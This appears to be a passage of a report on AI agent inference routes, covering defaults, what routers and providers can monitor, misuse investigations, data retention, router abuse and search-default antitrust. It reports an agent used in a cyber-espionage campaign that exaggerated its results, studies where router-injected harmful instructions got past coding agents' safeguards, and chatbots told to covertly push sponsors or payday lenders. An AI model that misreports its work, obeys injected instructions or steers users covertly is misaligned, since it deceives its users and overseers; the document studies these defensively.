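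A better test would compare a provider's share of new users in two frameworks, only one of which changes its default. Suppose provider X's share rises from 20% to 50% when framework A makes X its default, and from 20% to 28% over the same period in framework B. The estimated effect of the default is (50 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 22 percentage points. Subtracting B's increase removes the effect of anything that made X more attractive to everyone, such as a price cut.

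Because OpenClaw keeps an existing primary model, a new default should mainly affect new installations. If existing users move to X just as quickly as new users, a better model or a lower price is a more likely reason than the default.

The comparison still depends on several assumptions. *Demand for LLMs* states two for its study of model releases, that nothing else of similar importance happens at the same time and that the release doesn't draw people to or from the platform being studied. The August installer probably violates the second, because it made OpenClaw easier for less technical people to set up. The data also have to come from the framework, since a user who moves from OpenRouter to a direct account no longer appears in OpenRouter's records. The researchers would also need to wait for customers to adjust. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter's customers take about five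 and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change, so 11 weeks would capture about three quarters of it.

The cleanest test of a default's effect would change the provider but keep the model the same. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost nearly the same from every provider that sells them. If a framework moved its default for Claude from Anthropic to Amazon, and most new users' requests followed, neither the model's quality nor its price could be the main reason. Differences in speed and reliability would still need checking.

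A default can also reduce concentration. Suppose three providers would have 60%, 20% and 20% of users if everyone had to choose, which gives an index of 4,400. A default that moves 20 points from the largest provider to one of the smaller two lowers the index to 3,600, while one that moves 10 points from each of the smaller two to the largest raises it to 6,600. Calculating this for a real framework would require only each consenting user's installation date, provider and number of tokens used, not anyone's emails or prompts.

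## What the operator of a route can monitor

The companies on a route receive far more than dates and token counts. Someone who read a single request from the school agent could learn the child's name, the school and the family's plans for Thursday.

### Who sees what

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "deployer" for a company that runs an AI system and serves it to users. For a personal agent, the deployer is usually the provider. A deployer can see all of the model's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them. An outside service such as Telegram sees only the part that concerns its own service.

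The table extends this to the whole route, for an ordinary user without a special privacy contract.

| Party | Who the user is | Payment | Prompts and tool results | Proposed actions | What was done in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, on the user's computer | The accounts the user has connected | The credential, not the bank card | All | All | Whatever its tools report |
| Operating system | The device's owner | Only purchases through its maker's store | Technically within reach, since the framework runs on it | Technically within reach | Much of what happens on the device |
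| Router | Its own customer | Yes | All that pass through it | All that pass through it | Only what later requests mention |
| Provider, reached directly | Its own customer | Yes | All that it receives | All that its model produces | What later requests mention, and the results of any tools it runs itself |
| Provider, reached through a router | Often only the router's account | The router's payments | All that it receives | All that its model produces | As above |
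| Developer of an open-weight model that another firm runs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Service the agent acts on, such as Telegram | Its own customer | Nothing about inference | Only what the agent sends it | Only those that reach it | What happened on that service |

The first row describes the OpenClaw program, which handles every message on the parent's computer. The foundation that makes OpenClaw receives those messages only if the software sends them to it.

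Nobody on the route has a full view of the last column. When the model proposes a Telegram message, the provider learns whether the framework sent it only from the next request, which includes the tool's result. If the parent stops the agent before then, that request never arrives. Telegram knows that it delivered the message but hasn't seen the instructions behind it. No company in the table knows whether the child did the worksheet.

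### Why a router handles readable text

Encryption protects a request only between the two ends of a connection, and when an agent uses a router, the router is one of those ends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts the request, checks the customer's credential and attaches the credential for one of its own accounts with a provider. The router then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, passes the reply back and records the tokens used.

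The customer's credential travels inside the same encrypted connection as the prompt, so opening the connection to check one exposes the other. For the length of each request, the router therefore holds the prompt, the tool results, the proposed actions and any passwords that happen to be in the text. (It could also alter them, which is a different danger from reading them.)

The software has to handle readable text, but the company operating it can be prevented from reading that text. Xie and colleagues built a router in which only a small program inside a hardware enclave, a sealed part of the processor, handles the text. The user's computer checks that the enclave is running the expected program before sending anything. The program is 851 lines long and adds about six milliseconds per request. The design depends on the hardware being secure, and the provider still receives everything in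 readable form.

Even then, the operator can see the length and timing of each request and reply, the customer's credential, the chosen provider and the number of tokens. From these, the operator could work out that the inbox watcher wakes every half-hour and has more to do on weekday afternoons.

Sealing a router also removes one place to look for misuse. OpenAI now expects approved routers to investigate suspected violations, but the operator of a sealed router couldn't read the conversations. It could still match the time of a request to an account, so if OpenAI, which would see the text, reported a suspicious request, the operator might be able to find the customer who sent it. That may be a reasonable division of labour.

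### Labels that identify the framework

An operator can see labels that the agent framework deliberately adds to requests. Hermes Agent tags every request it sends to Nous Portal with its version number, as in `client=hermes-client-v0.13.0`. This includes requests for side jobs such as summarising as well as the main conversation. Nous Research says the tag lets the Portal distinguish Hermes traffic from that of other clients.

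With these tags, Nous Research can count requests by framework and version without reading any of them. If a release changed a default, the company could compare which models Portal users run on the old version and on the new one.

Hermes sends a different label to OpenCode, another company that sells access to models. This label is a code that identifies the conversation. OpenCode uses it to keep related requests on the same server so that it can reuse recently processed text. According to Nous Research, the code carries no personal data, but it lets OpenCode group requests from the same conversation, including those the agent makes in the background after answering the user.

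Both are more limited than the agent identifier Chan and colleagues describe, which would travel with the agent's actions. A bank could then tell that an agent had requested a payment, and perhaps which agent, whose it was and who ran it. The Hermes tag stops at the Portal, so if the parent's agent emailed the school, the teacher could not tell from the tag that software had written the message.

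### From an automated flag to a ban

Providers handle too much text for people to read, so monitoring starts with software. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, check the traffic, and some can block a request immediately. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists the company's enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public information among the starting points.

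People then review some of what the software has flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems can miss the intent behind a worrying signal. A reviewer may dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately, and it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI refers some cases to the police.

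Human review matters because even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm. Its classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That adds about 10,000 mistaken flags, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to someone dangerous. Banning every flagged account would be unfair to thousands of people, but reviewing them means that employees read parts of thousands of innocent people's conversations.

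Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans show that Anthropic catches some misuse, but nobody can calculate its success rate without knowing how much it missed.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and made several requests a second at peak. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

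By then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. The attackers had told Claude that they were security professionals doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it isn't clear how long detection took. It probably came early enough to protect some of the 30 targets, but not all.

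In a Canadian case, the failure came at the last step, deciding whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account. After a reviewer examined it, OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Police alleged that about eight months later the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

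In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's head of global policy said that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it refers a case, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the suspect had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting repeat offenders had missed and which the company found only after the suspect's name became public.

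The software worked in this case, at least for the first account, and better detection alone would not have got the information to the police. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Looser criteria will presumably also produce more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

### How long the records last

An operator can screen a request as it passes without storing it. Chan and colleagues compare this with a chat app that automatically deletes abusive messages without saving anyone's conversations. But investigating a request later requires a saved record for a reviewer to read.

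The main exception to ordinary record-keeping is for business customers. By early 2024, some cloud companies offered certain customers access to models without logging, while still screening for abuse in real time. "Without logging" could be slightly misleading, since Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Providers now often call this arrangement zero data retention. They have aimed it mainly at companies with trade secrets to protect, so a parent with a consumer plan is probably on the standard terms.

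Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which zero retention limited an investigation. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutes. Part of the platform's traffic ran through a zero-retention service, so the investigators could not see what that traffic contained. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other affected developers, but the operator was back within days.

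Anthropic concludes that it can't safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities without keeping some data and checking who its users are. The case supports this conclusion, because the classifier blocked the request without revealing who was behind it. The conclusion also serves Anthropic's interest in knowing more about its customers.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, so it must keep at least some users' records for that long. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

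Each company on an inference route sets its own retention period for the records it keeps, so no single period covers the whole route. If a router deletes everything immediately but the provider keeps requests for 30 days, the text survives for 30 days. A fallback or side job can add another company with its own retention period.

A provider can also hold an agent's text for much longer than its stated retention period, because the agent keeps resending it. Suppose the provider deletes each request after 30 days, and the teacher's email stays in the agent's conversation for two weeks. The last request containing the email goes out on day 14, so the provider has a copy until day 44. The provider also has a copy of anything in the long-term memory file for as long as the agent is running, because OpenClaw normally includes that file in every turn.

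### The case for watching the route

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as options to study, not as rules to impose at once. A provider is well placed to supply all three because it already has the agent's inputs and outputs.

Oversight is more practical when there are few operators, because a regulator could talk to a dozen companies but not to millions of households. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that deployers probably accounted for much of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. This is less true on OpenRouter, where agents rely heavily on open-weight models that many firms can host. All of that traffic still passes through the router, whichever firm runs the model, so monitoring the router would cover those users' activity more completely than monitoring any one host.

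Operators on the route can also notice harm early. A social network usually sees an influence campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while someone is still planning it and inventing fake supporters. An operator with many customers can spot patterns that no single user could. Chan and colleagues give the example of many agents moving money or data at the same moment. Each transfer might be harmless alone, but together they could overload a bank or a server.

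Finally, an operator can stop an agent. The framework can't take its next step until a model answers, so refusing the next request halts the work, including that of any other agents running on the same account. A milder option is to pause the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest holding an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. If an agent misread an email and was about to pay for 30 places on a school trip, the parent using it could then cancel the payment.

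Refusing a request can't undo what the agent has already done, and a framework with a fallback may continue with another company's model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software agents can produce detailed records of their own activity, which arguably makes them easier to inspect than human agents, but that they act too fast and are too numerous for traditional monitoring. Software would therefore have to do most of the stopping, and it would flag some requests by mistake.

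### Fragments without outcomes

Each operator sees only the part of an activity that passes through its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models.

An operator that sees only part of a scheme can miss the deception, as a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic discovered in April 2026 shows. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told they were meeting humans. Another company's model suggested replies for the few real people on the apps, and a third model made the pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception.

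Companies can combine the fragments by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did here with other developers and the app stores. This sharing helps against fraud, but it would be much less welcome if it included ordinary families' correspondence. A parent whose requests go to three providers gets some privacy because none of them sees all the requests.

The text can also be wrong about what happened. During the espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who relied on the transcript alone would have counted too many successful intrusions, so Anthropic had to check them separately. With influence campaigns, Anthropic can't see what happens after the material is published, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn whether people paid attention, and in most cases few did.

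An account name does not prove who is using the account. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report used a key stolen from a victim for about three weeks, and the activity appeared under the victim's name. An automatic ban would stop such an attack, but it would also cut off the victim.

The operator of a route cannot monitor local models, because no request leaves the user's machine. Chan and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Companies that rent out computing power could ask questions about very large deployments, and services such as banks could require agents to identify themselves. A family running one model at home would be too small to be questioned, and there is little reason to question it. Its agent would have to identify itself only when it tried to do something that affected others, which seems a better place for a check than the family's own computer. But if banks accepted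 agents only from a few approved companies, people would have to use those companies even if they disliked how their data was handled.

### Monitoring reaches private life

While a search engine receives the questions people decide to type, an agent's provider receives whatever the agent needs for its work. This may include the user's inbox, calendar and messages from people who never agreed to share them with the provider. In the example, OpenAI receives a message that the teacher wrote to a parent. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about agents will amount to information about their users, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much passes through one intermediary. Governments are also interested in such records, although OpenAI (2026) commits to releasing them only under valid legal process or in an emergency.

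These risks depend heavily on who can see which records. Chan and colleagues distinguish aggregated, de-identified and identifiable records, and argue that nobody should get more detail than their purpose requires. A researcher studying defaults needs only totals. An engineer investigating why agents keep sending duplicate messages might need individual logs with the names removed. Someone investigating a particular crime may need the name, but could first have to show an independent adjudicator a compelling reason.

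They also suggest collecting more information where the stakes are higher. That would justify detailed logs for an agent that trades shares or orders laboratory supplies, but not for one that reminds a family about homework. But both agents may send their requests to the same address, so the provider has to examine the text at least briefly to tell them apart.

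## How control of a route can be abused

A company that screens a family's requests for signs of crime can also read them for its own purposes, and a router can change a reply on its way back to the agent. Capture means using such a position to serve the operator or a third party against the interests of the people who depend on the route. An operator could steal information from the text, alter replies, serve a cheaper model than the customer paid for or promote a sponsor's products. A court can also make the operator keep records its users wanted deleted. Commercial cutoffs, like the one OpenAI planned for Cursor, are a different use of the same position. Researchers have caught routers stealing, but they have shown hidden sponsorship only in experiments.

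### Routers that steal

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. They used decoys, including credentials for Amazon's cloud and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Seventeen routers touched the cloud credentials and one emptied the wallet. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies, and two used triggers designed to evade detection.

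About 4% of the routers touched the decoy cloud credentials and 2% inserted code. These were real services, but the sample leans towards obscure sellers, so the rates probably don't apply to established routers such as OpenRouter. The test also detects theft only when someone tries to use a decoy, so it would have missed a router that copied a family's emails and sold them a year later.

Even an honest router can expose its customers if it buys access from someone it hasn't checked. Liu and colleagues found that a leaked OpenAI key was used for 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens. The researchers' poorly secured decoy services attracted two billion tokens of billed use and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already acting without asking for approval.

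Running the router oneself doesn't remove the risk either. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the people who installed them, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

### What agents do with an altered reply

A person can ignore a strange reply from a chatbot, but an agent may act on it. Fu and colleagues measured this by placing a router they controlled between models and four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode). They recorded the agents working on three real software bugs, then replayed the recordings with one harmful instruction added to each run. They wrote 400 of these instructions, covering data theft, malicious code, faulty code and tampered software packages, so each set-up had 1,200 runs.

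The four agents' own safeguards blocked none of the harmful instructions in any permission mode tested, including modes meant to restrict the agent to planning. Some agents had an automated reviewer, but its requests went through the same router.

The original work mostly continued as normal. In a comparison of four models running in Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would probably have noticed nothing.

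Checks that didn't depend on the router worked better. A separate reviewing model, contacted directly, blocked 39% to 64% of the harmful instructions, depending on the model used and how subtle the changes were. A list of approved websites and software packages blocked 31% to 44%. Both methods also stopped legitimate work. In the subtler tests, more than half of the actions blocked by one reviewing model were harmless.

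The 0% result covers only these set-ups. The study used three tasks and ran each combination once. Coding agents can also run almost any command, while an attacker can do less with an inbox watcher that can only read email and send Telegram messages. The attacker could still use it to send a parent false information about where to collect their child.

The experiment doesn't show how often real routers alter replies. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies. Most of these routers had public prices and took credit cards or PayPal, so they were probably more respectable than those in Liu's sample. The test requests were also isolated questions from software that never acted on the replies, so the test would have missed a router that altered replies only for valuable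 targets.

Wu and colleagues found that four routers returned a total of 30 tool instructions even though the requests had forbidden them. One router returned 24 of the 30, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test. Each instruction named a dummy tool that did nothing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the router or a company behind it was responsible, but the finding is a good reason for a framework to enforce its own permissions instead of assuming that replies will comply with them.

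### Getting the model one paid for

A router or provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this among "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 endpoints (each a model offered by one service), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. One Gemini model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37% through the resellers.

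This is strong evidence that customers weren't getting the same service, but weaker evidence of what they got instead. The researchers describe a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof. They also left out routers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter.

More recently, Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers by asking each one 25 questions, five times each, and comparing the answers with those from the developer's own service. Seven of the ten cheap routers gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few routers, the gap between the price groups could be chance (*p* = 0.07). In the worst case, a router got 41% of the Claude questions right, compared with 100% for Anthropic's own service.

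When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six routers again gave different answers for at least one model. Another router, which charged the official price, had passed the first time but now scored 25 percentage points below OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others got the same question right. The router may have been sending some requests to an older model. But hidden instructions can also lower scores, and one of the other routers appeared to add instructions meant for a coding tool to its customers' requests.

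Passing such a test is weak evidence that a router always uses the requested model. Wu and colleagues simulated a router that secretly answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged this router only 4% of the time, though it always flagged one that replaced Astra completely.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why text alone is a poor test of which model produced it. Software trained to tell models apart did no better than chance when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model. Asking the model its name doesn't help much either, because the operator can instruct it to give a different one. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

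A newer method works better but has a narrower use. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the genuine model on the tester's own hardware and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each reply. Ordinary differences in settings tend to shift this measure for all the replies together, so the method adjusts for that shift and counts the replies that still look odd. The researchers tested it on 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request, with 10% of the replies coming from the substitute. Using 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. Two older methods never detected it in the comparable tests.

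The method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time across 26 endpoints reached through OpenRouter. Its threshold was set using local copies of the models, so the low rate is also mild evidence that those providers were serving what they advertised. But in one type of request, the method never detected one of the substitutes, an earlier release of the same model. It also needs the model's files, so it can check open-weight models but not GPT or Claude.

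Customers can also pay for tokens they didn't send. For identical requests, five routers in Wu and colleagues' study reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer's own service did. In one test, OpenAI counted 36 tokens and a router counted 4,418. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that router had charged for the extra tokens. The extra tokens may have come from hidden instructions or just a different way of counting.

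Most of the extra tokens were discounted. At the prices assumed in the earlier cost example, an extra 4,200 tokens per request would add about $9 a month to the school agent's bill for 4,500 requests, and an extra 60,000 per request would add $135.

### Favouring a sponsor

A model can work exactly as advertised and still serve interests other than the user's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

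| How the researchers promoted the books | Share of people who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page listing them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showing them first but describing them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% |

The label made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot hid its aim, only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than with search.

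Nobody lost much by choosing one novel over another, and most people who had kept their book instead of taking a dollar still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested choices with more at stake. They told 12 models that an airline was a sponsor, then asked them for help choosing between its flight and one that cost about half as much. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsor's flight 47% of the time on average, and the two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, both OpenAI models did so in every conversation with a user in financial trouble.

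When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates for flights fell to 1% and zero. A parent wouldn't be there to ask an agent working in the background for this, but a framework could include it in the standing rules that accompany every request. Maier and colleagues didn't test that, and it might not help if the provider had trained the model to favour a sponsor.

An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If a sponsor's phone has the best camera, the assistant could ask about photography but not battery life. The user would answer truthfully and the recommendation would follow from those answers, but another phone might suit the user better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examined this kind of steering with simulated shoppers and does not claim that it has harmed real ones.

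Advertising is already a large business for OpenAI. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). A language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction helps determine which ad appears (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

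OpenAI says its ads are labelled, are separate from the answers and don't influence them. A labelled ad beside an answer isn't capture, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's claim is false, but outsiders have little way to check it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, calls the neutrality of popular assistants unclear, partly because the companies behind them may have conflicting commercial interests.

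The worry is greater for agents. An ad works only if someone sees it, and no one is watching when an agent orders printer ink overnight. A sponsor could influence that purchase only by changing what the agent does. No one has shown that a provider does this, so for now the worry is based on providers' incentives.

### When a court orders a provider to keep chats

People who don't control a route can also use its records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that people were using ChatGPT to access their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

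The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. It would have covered a parent running an inbox watcher on an ordinary OpenAI key, and the teacher whose emails the agent read. OpenAI normally deleted the agent's requests after 30 days, but under the order it had to keep one sent on 20 May long after 19 June.

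The two sides later agreed to end the requirement, and Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for most chats from 26 September, but had to keep the records it had already set aside. That November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Those chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI had them regardless of that order.

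This was all proper, since the publishers had a legitimate claim and a judge supervised the process. But it shows that a provider can keep a promise to delete conversations only if courts allow it, and that people with no part in a dispute can have their conversations drawn into it. A zero-retention agreement gave stronger protection than the delete button because it left much less to preserve. A government could seek the same kind of records to watch its critics, and it is reasonable to fear this, though it did not happen in this case.

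### A router that its operator can't read

The sealed router from the previous section, which Xie and colleagues built, is meant to prevent theft and alteration by letting only a small sealed program handle the readable text. The user's computer has to make sure that this program is the right one, which takes several steps:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code. Anyone can read it, build it and calculate its fingerprint, a code that changes if any part of the program changes. A public log records the fingerprint, so the operator can't quietly show different versions to different customers.
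2. When the agent connects, the user's computer sends a random number. The processor returns a signed statement containing that number, the fingerprint of the program it is running and the identity of the connection. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement.
3. The user's computer compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
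4. The program passes the request on unchanged. The operator can choose among approved providers, but their addresses are part of the program, so the operator can't send the text anywhere else.

This kind of proof is called attestation. In the researchers' tests, all attacks of the kinds Liu and colleagues described worked against an ordinary router, but none worked against the sealed one.

The router adds roughly six milliseconds to a short request, about two of them for sealing. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, about the size of a large photo. The school agent's requests are around 80 kilobytes, so their delay would be well below 52 milliseconds. Replies from real providers took about a second, so few people would notice the added delay.

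The design has several gaps. Xie and colleagues warn that the operator can still see the size and timing of each piece of a reply, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text. Padding the pieces to a standard size would help, but they haven't built that. The operator also keeps the billing records, so sealing wouldn't stop it from overcharging. Somebody also has to check that the published program does what it is supposed to do. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

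### What going direct leaves in place

An agent that connects directly to OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't go through a router, which is a big improvement over using an anonymous discount seller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services they identified, and that four had already shut down. A large provider has a reputation to lose and can be located and taken to court.

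But the provider still reads the text, chooses which model answers, counts the tokens and writes the final reply. The encrypted connection proves that the agent has reached OpenAI, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI does next. The table shows which problems each route would solve.

| Abuse | Best evidence so far | Would a sealed router prevent it? | Would going direct prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
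| A router steals credentials | Observed in real routers | Yes, if the hardware and program are sound | Yes |
| A router alters replies | Observed in real routers; the effect on agents shown only in tests | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| A company serves a cheaper model | Different answers observed; the cause is usually unproven | Only if the router is responsible | Only if the router is responsible |
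| A company bills for extra tokens | Observed at one router; the cause is unknown | No | Only if the router is responsible |
| An assistant covertly favours a sponsor | Shown only in experiments | Only if the router adds the instructions | Only if the router adds the instructions |
| An agent's background purchases favour a sponsor | Feared | Only if the router adds the instructions | Only if the router adds the instructions |
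| A court makes a provider keep records | Observed at OpenAI | No | No |

Providers could also use attestation. Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run their models on similar hardware, which could prove which model answered. Some services already offer this, according to Xie and colleagues, but only for the models they host. For Claude or GPT, the developer or a cloud host would have to adopt it. Even then, proof of which model ran wouldn't show that its developer had trained it to be impartial.

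## What lawsuits and choice screens did to search defaults

Governments have tried for about a decade to weaken Google's hold on web search defaults. The United States sued over the contracts that made Google the default. The European Union and Russia challenged similar contracts, and phones there also began to show a choice screen, a menu where the user picks one of several competing services. Google's share barely moved in the EU but fell much further in Russia. The American remedies date only from late 2025, and an appeals court may still change them.

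### What the default contracts said

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 more jurisdictions followed in December. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in web search and in the text ads shown with search results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes the contracts at the centre of the case. The brief presents the government's side, but it cites Mehta's ruling page by page.

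Before 2005, Google supplied search to Apple's Safari browser without asking for exclusivity. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default search engine. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked for the option to set a different default while still receiving its share, but Google refused.

Android phone makers got the Google Play app store for free. In return, they had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstall its search app and Chrome, which uses Google search by default. They could also add a rival's browser or search box, but only Samsung did. Other phone makers thought duplicate apps made a phone worse.

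Google also shared revenue with Samsung, Motorola and the big American carriers, on condition that they did not preinstall or promote a rival search service. These companies could have sold phones without the agreements, but Mehta found that they would have given up too much money.

Google paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021 under contracts that made it the default search engine, almost four times its other search costs combined. About half of all American searches went through those defaults. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which also use Google by default. Users could change the default at any time.

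### From defaults to monopoly

Mehta's ruling rests on his finding that users rarely change their default search engine, even though they can. Many don't know they have one, and others may give up looking for the setting, especially on a phone. Being the default is therefore by far the most efficient way for a search engine to reach people, and Google's contracts kept rivals from being the default in about half the market for years at a time. Under a 2001 appeals ruling against Microsoft, such contracts can count as exclusive even if rivals have other, less efficient ways to reach users.

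The contracts also kept rivals from improving. Search engines improve with data on what people type and click, and Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined (19 times as many on phones). It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, which would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. More queries also brought in more advertising revenue, some of which Google spent on the next round of contracts.

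This discouraged potential competitors. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years, partly because it had no efficient way to reach users. Apple could have launched its own search engine, but it had a good reason not to, since Google was paying it about $20 billion a year by 2022.

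Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, shows how learning from users can turn a small nudge into a large one. In this model, if advertising stays the same, being the default raises a search engine's share by:

σ / 2(*t* − *η*)

Here σ is the cost of switching, *t* is how strongly people's tastes differ, and *η* is how much a search engine improves as its share grows. Suppose σ is 0.04 and *t* is 1. If search engines don't learn from their users, *η* is 0 and the default is worth 2 percentage points. If *η* is 0.8, the default is worth 10 points at the same switching cost.

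The most disputable step in the argument is how much search engines learn from extra data. Allcott and colleagues, whose search experiment was described earlier, also studied Bing's internal records. They estimate that with Google's data, the share of Bing searches in which people click on a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, a small gain given how much more data Google has. But the estimate comes from queries that were new to Bing, depends on strong assumptions, and leaves out other benefits of size, such as spreading the cost of an index over more users. It also shows diminishing returns, so a smaller rival would gain more than Bing from each extra search. Mehta's finding that the contracts closed off the best distribution channel doesn't depend on this estimate.

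### Google's reply

Google argues that it won because people prefer its product. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that, in its appeal, Google says Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue. In a later filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google writes, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

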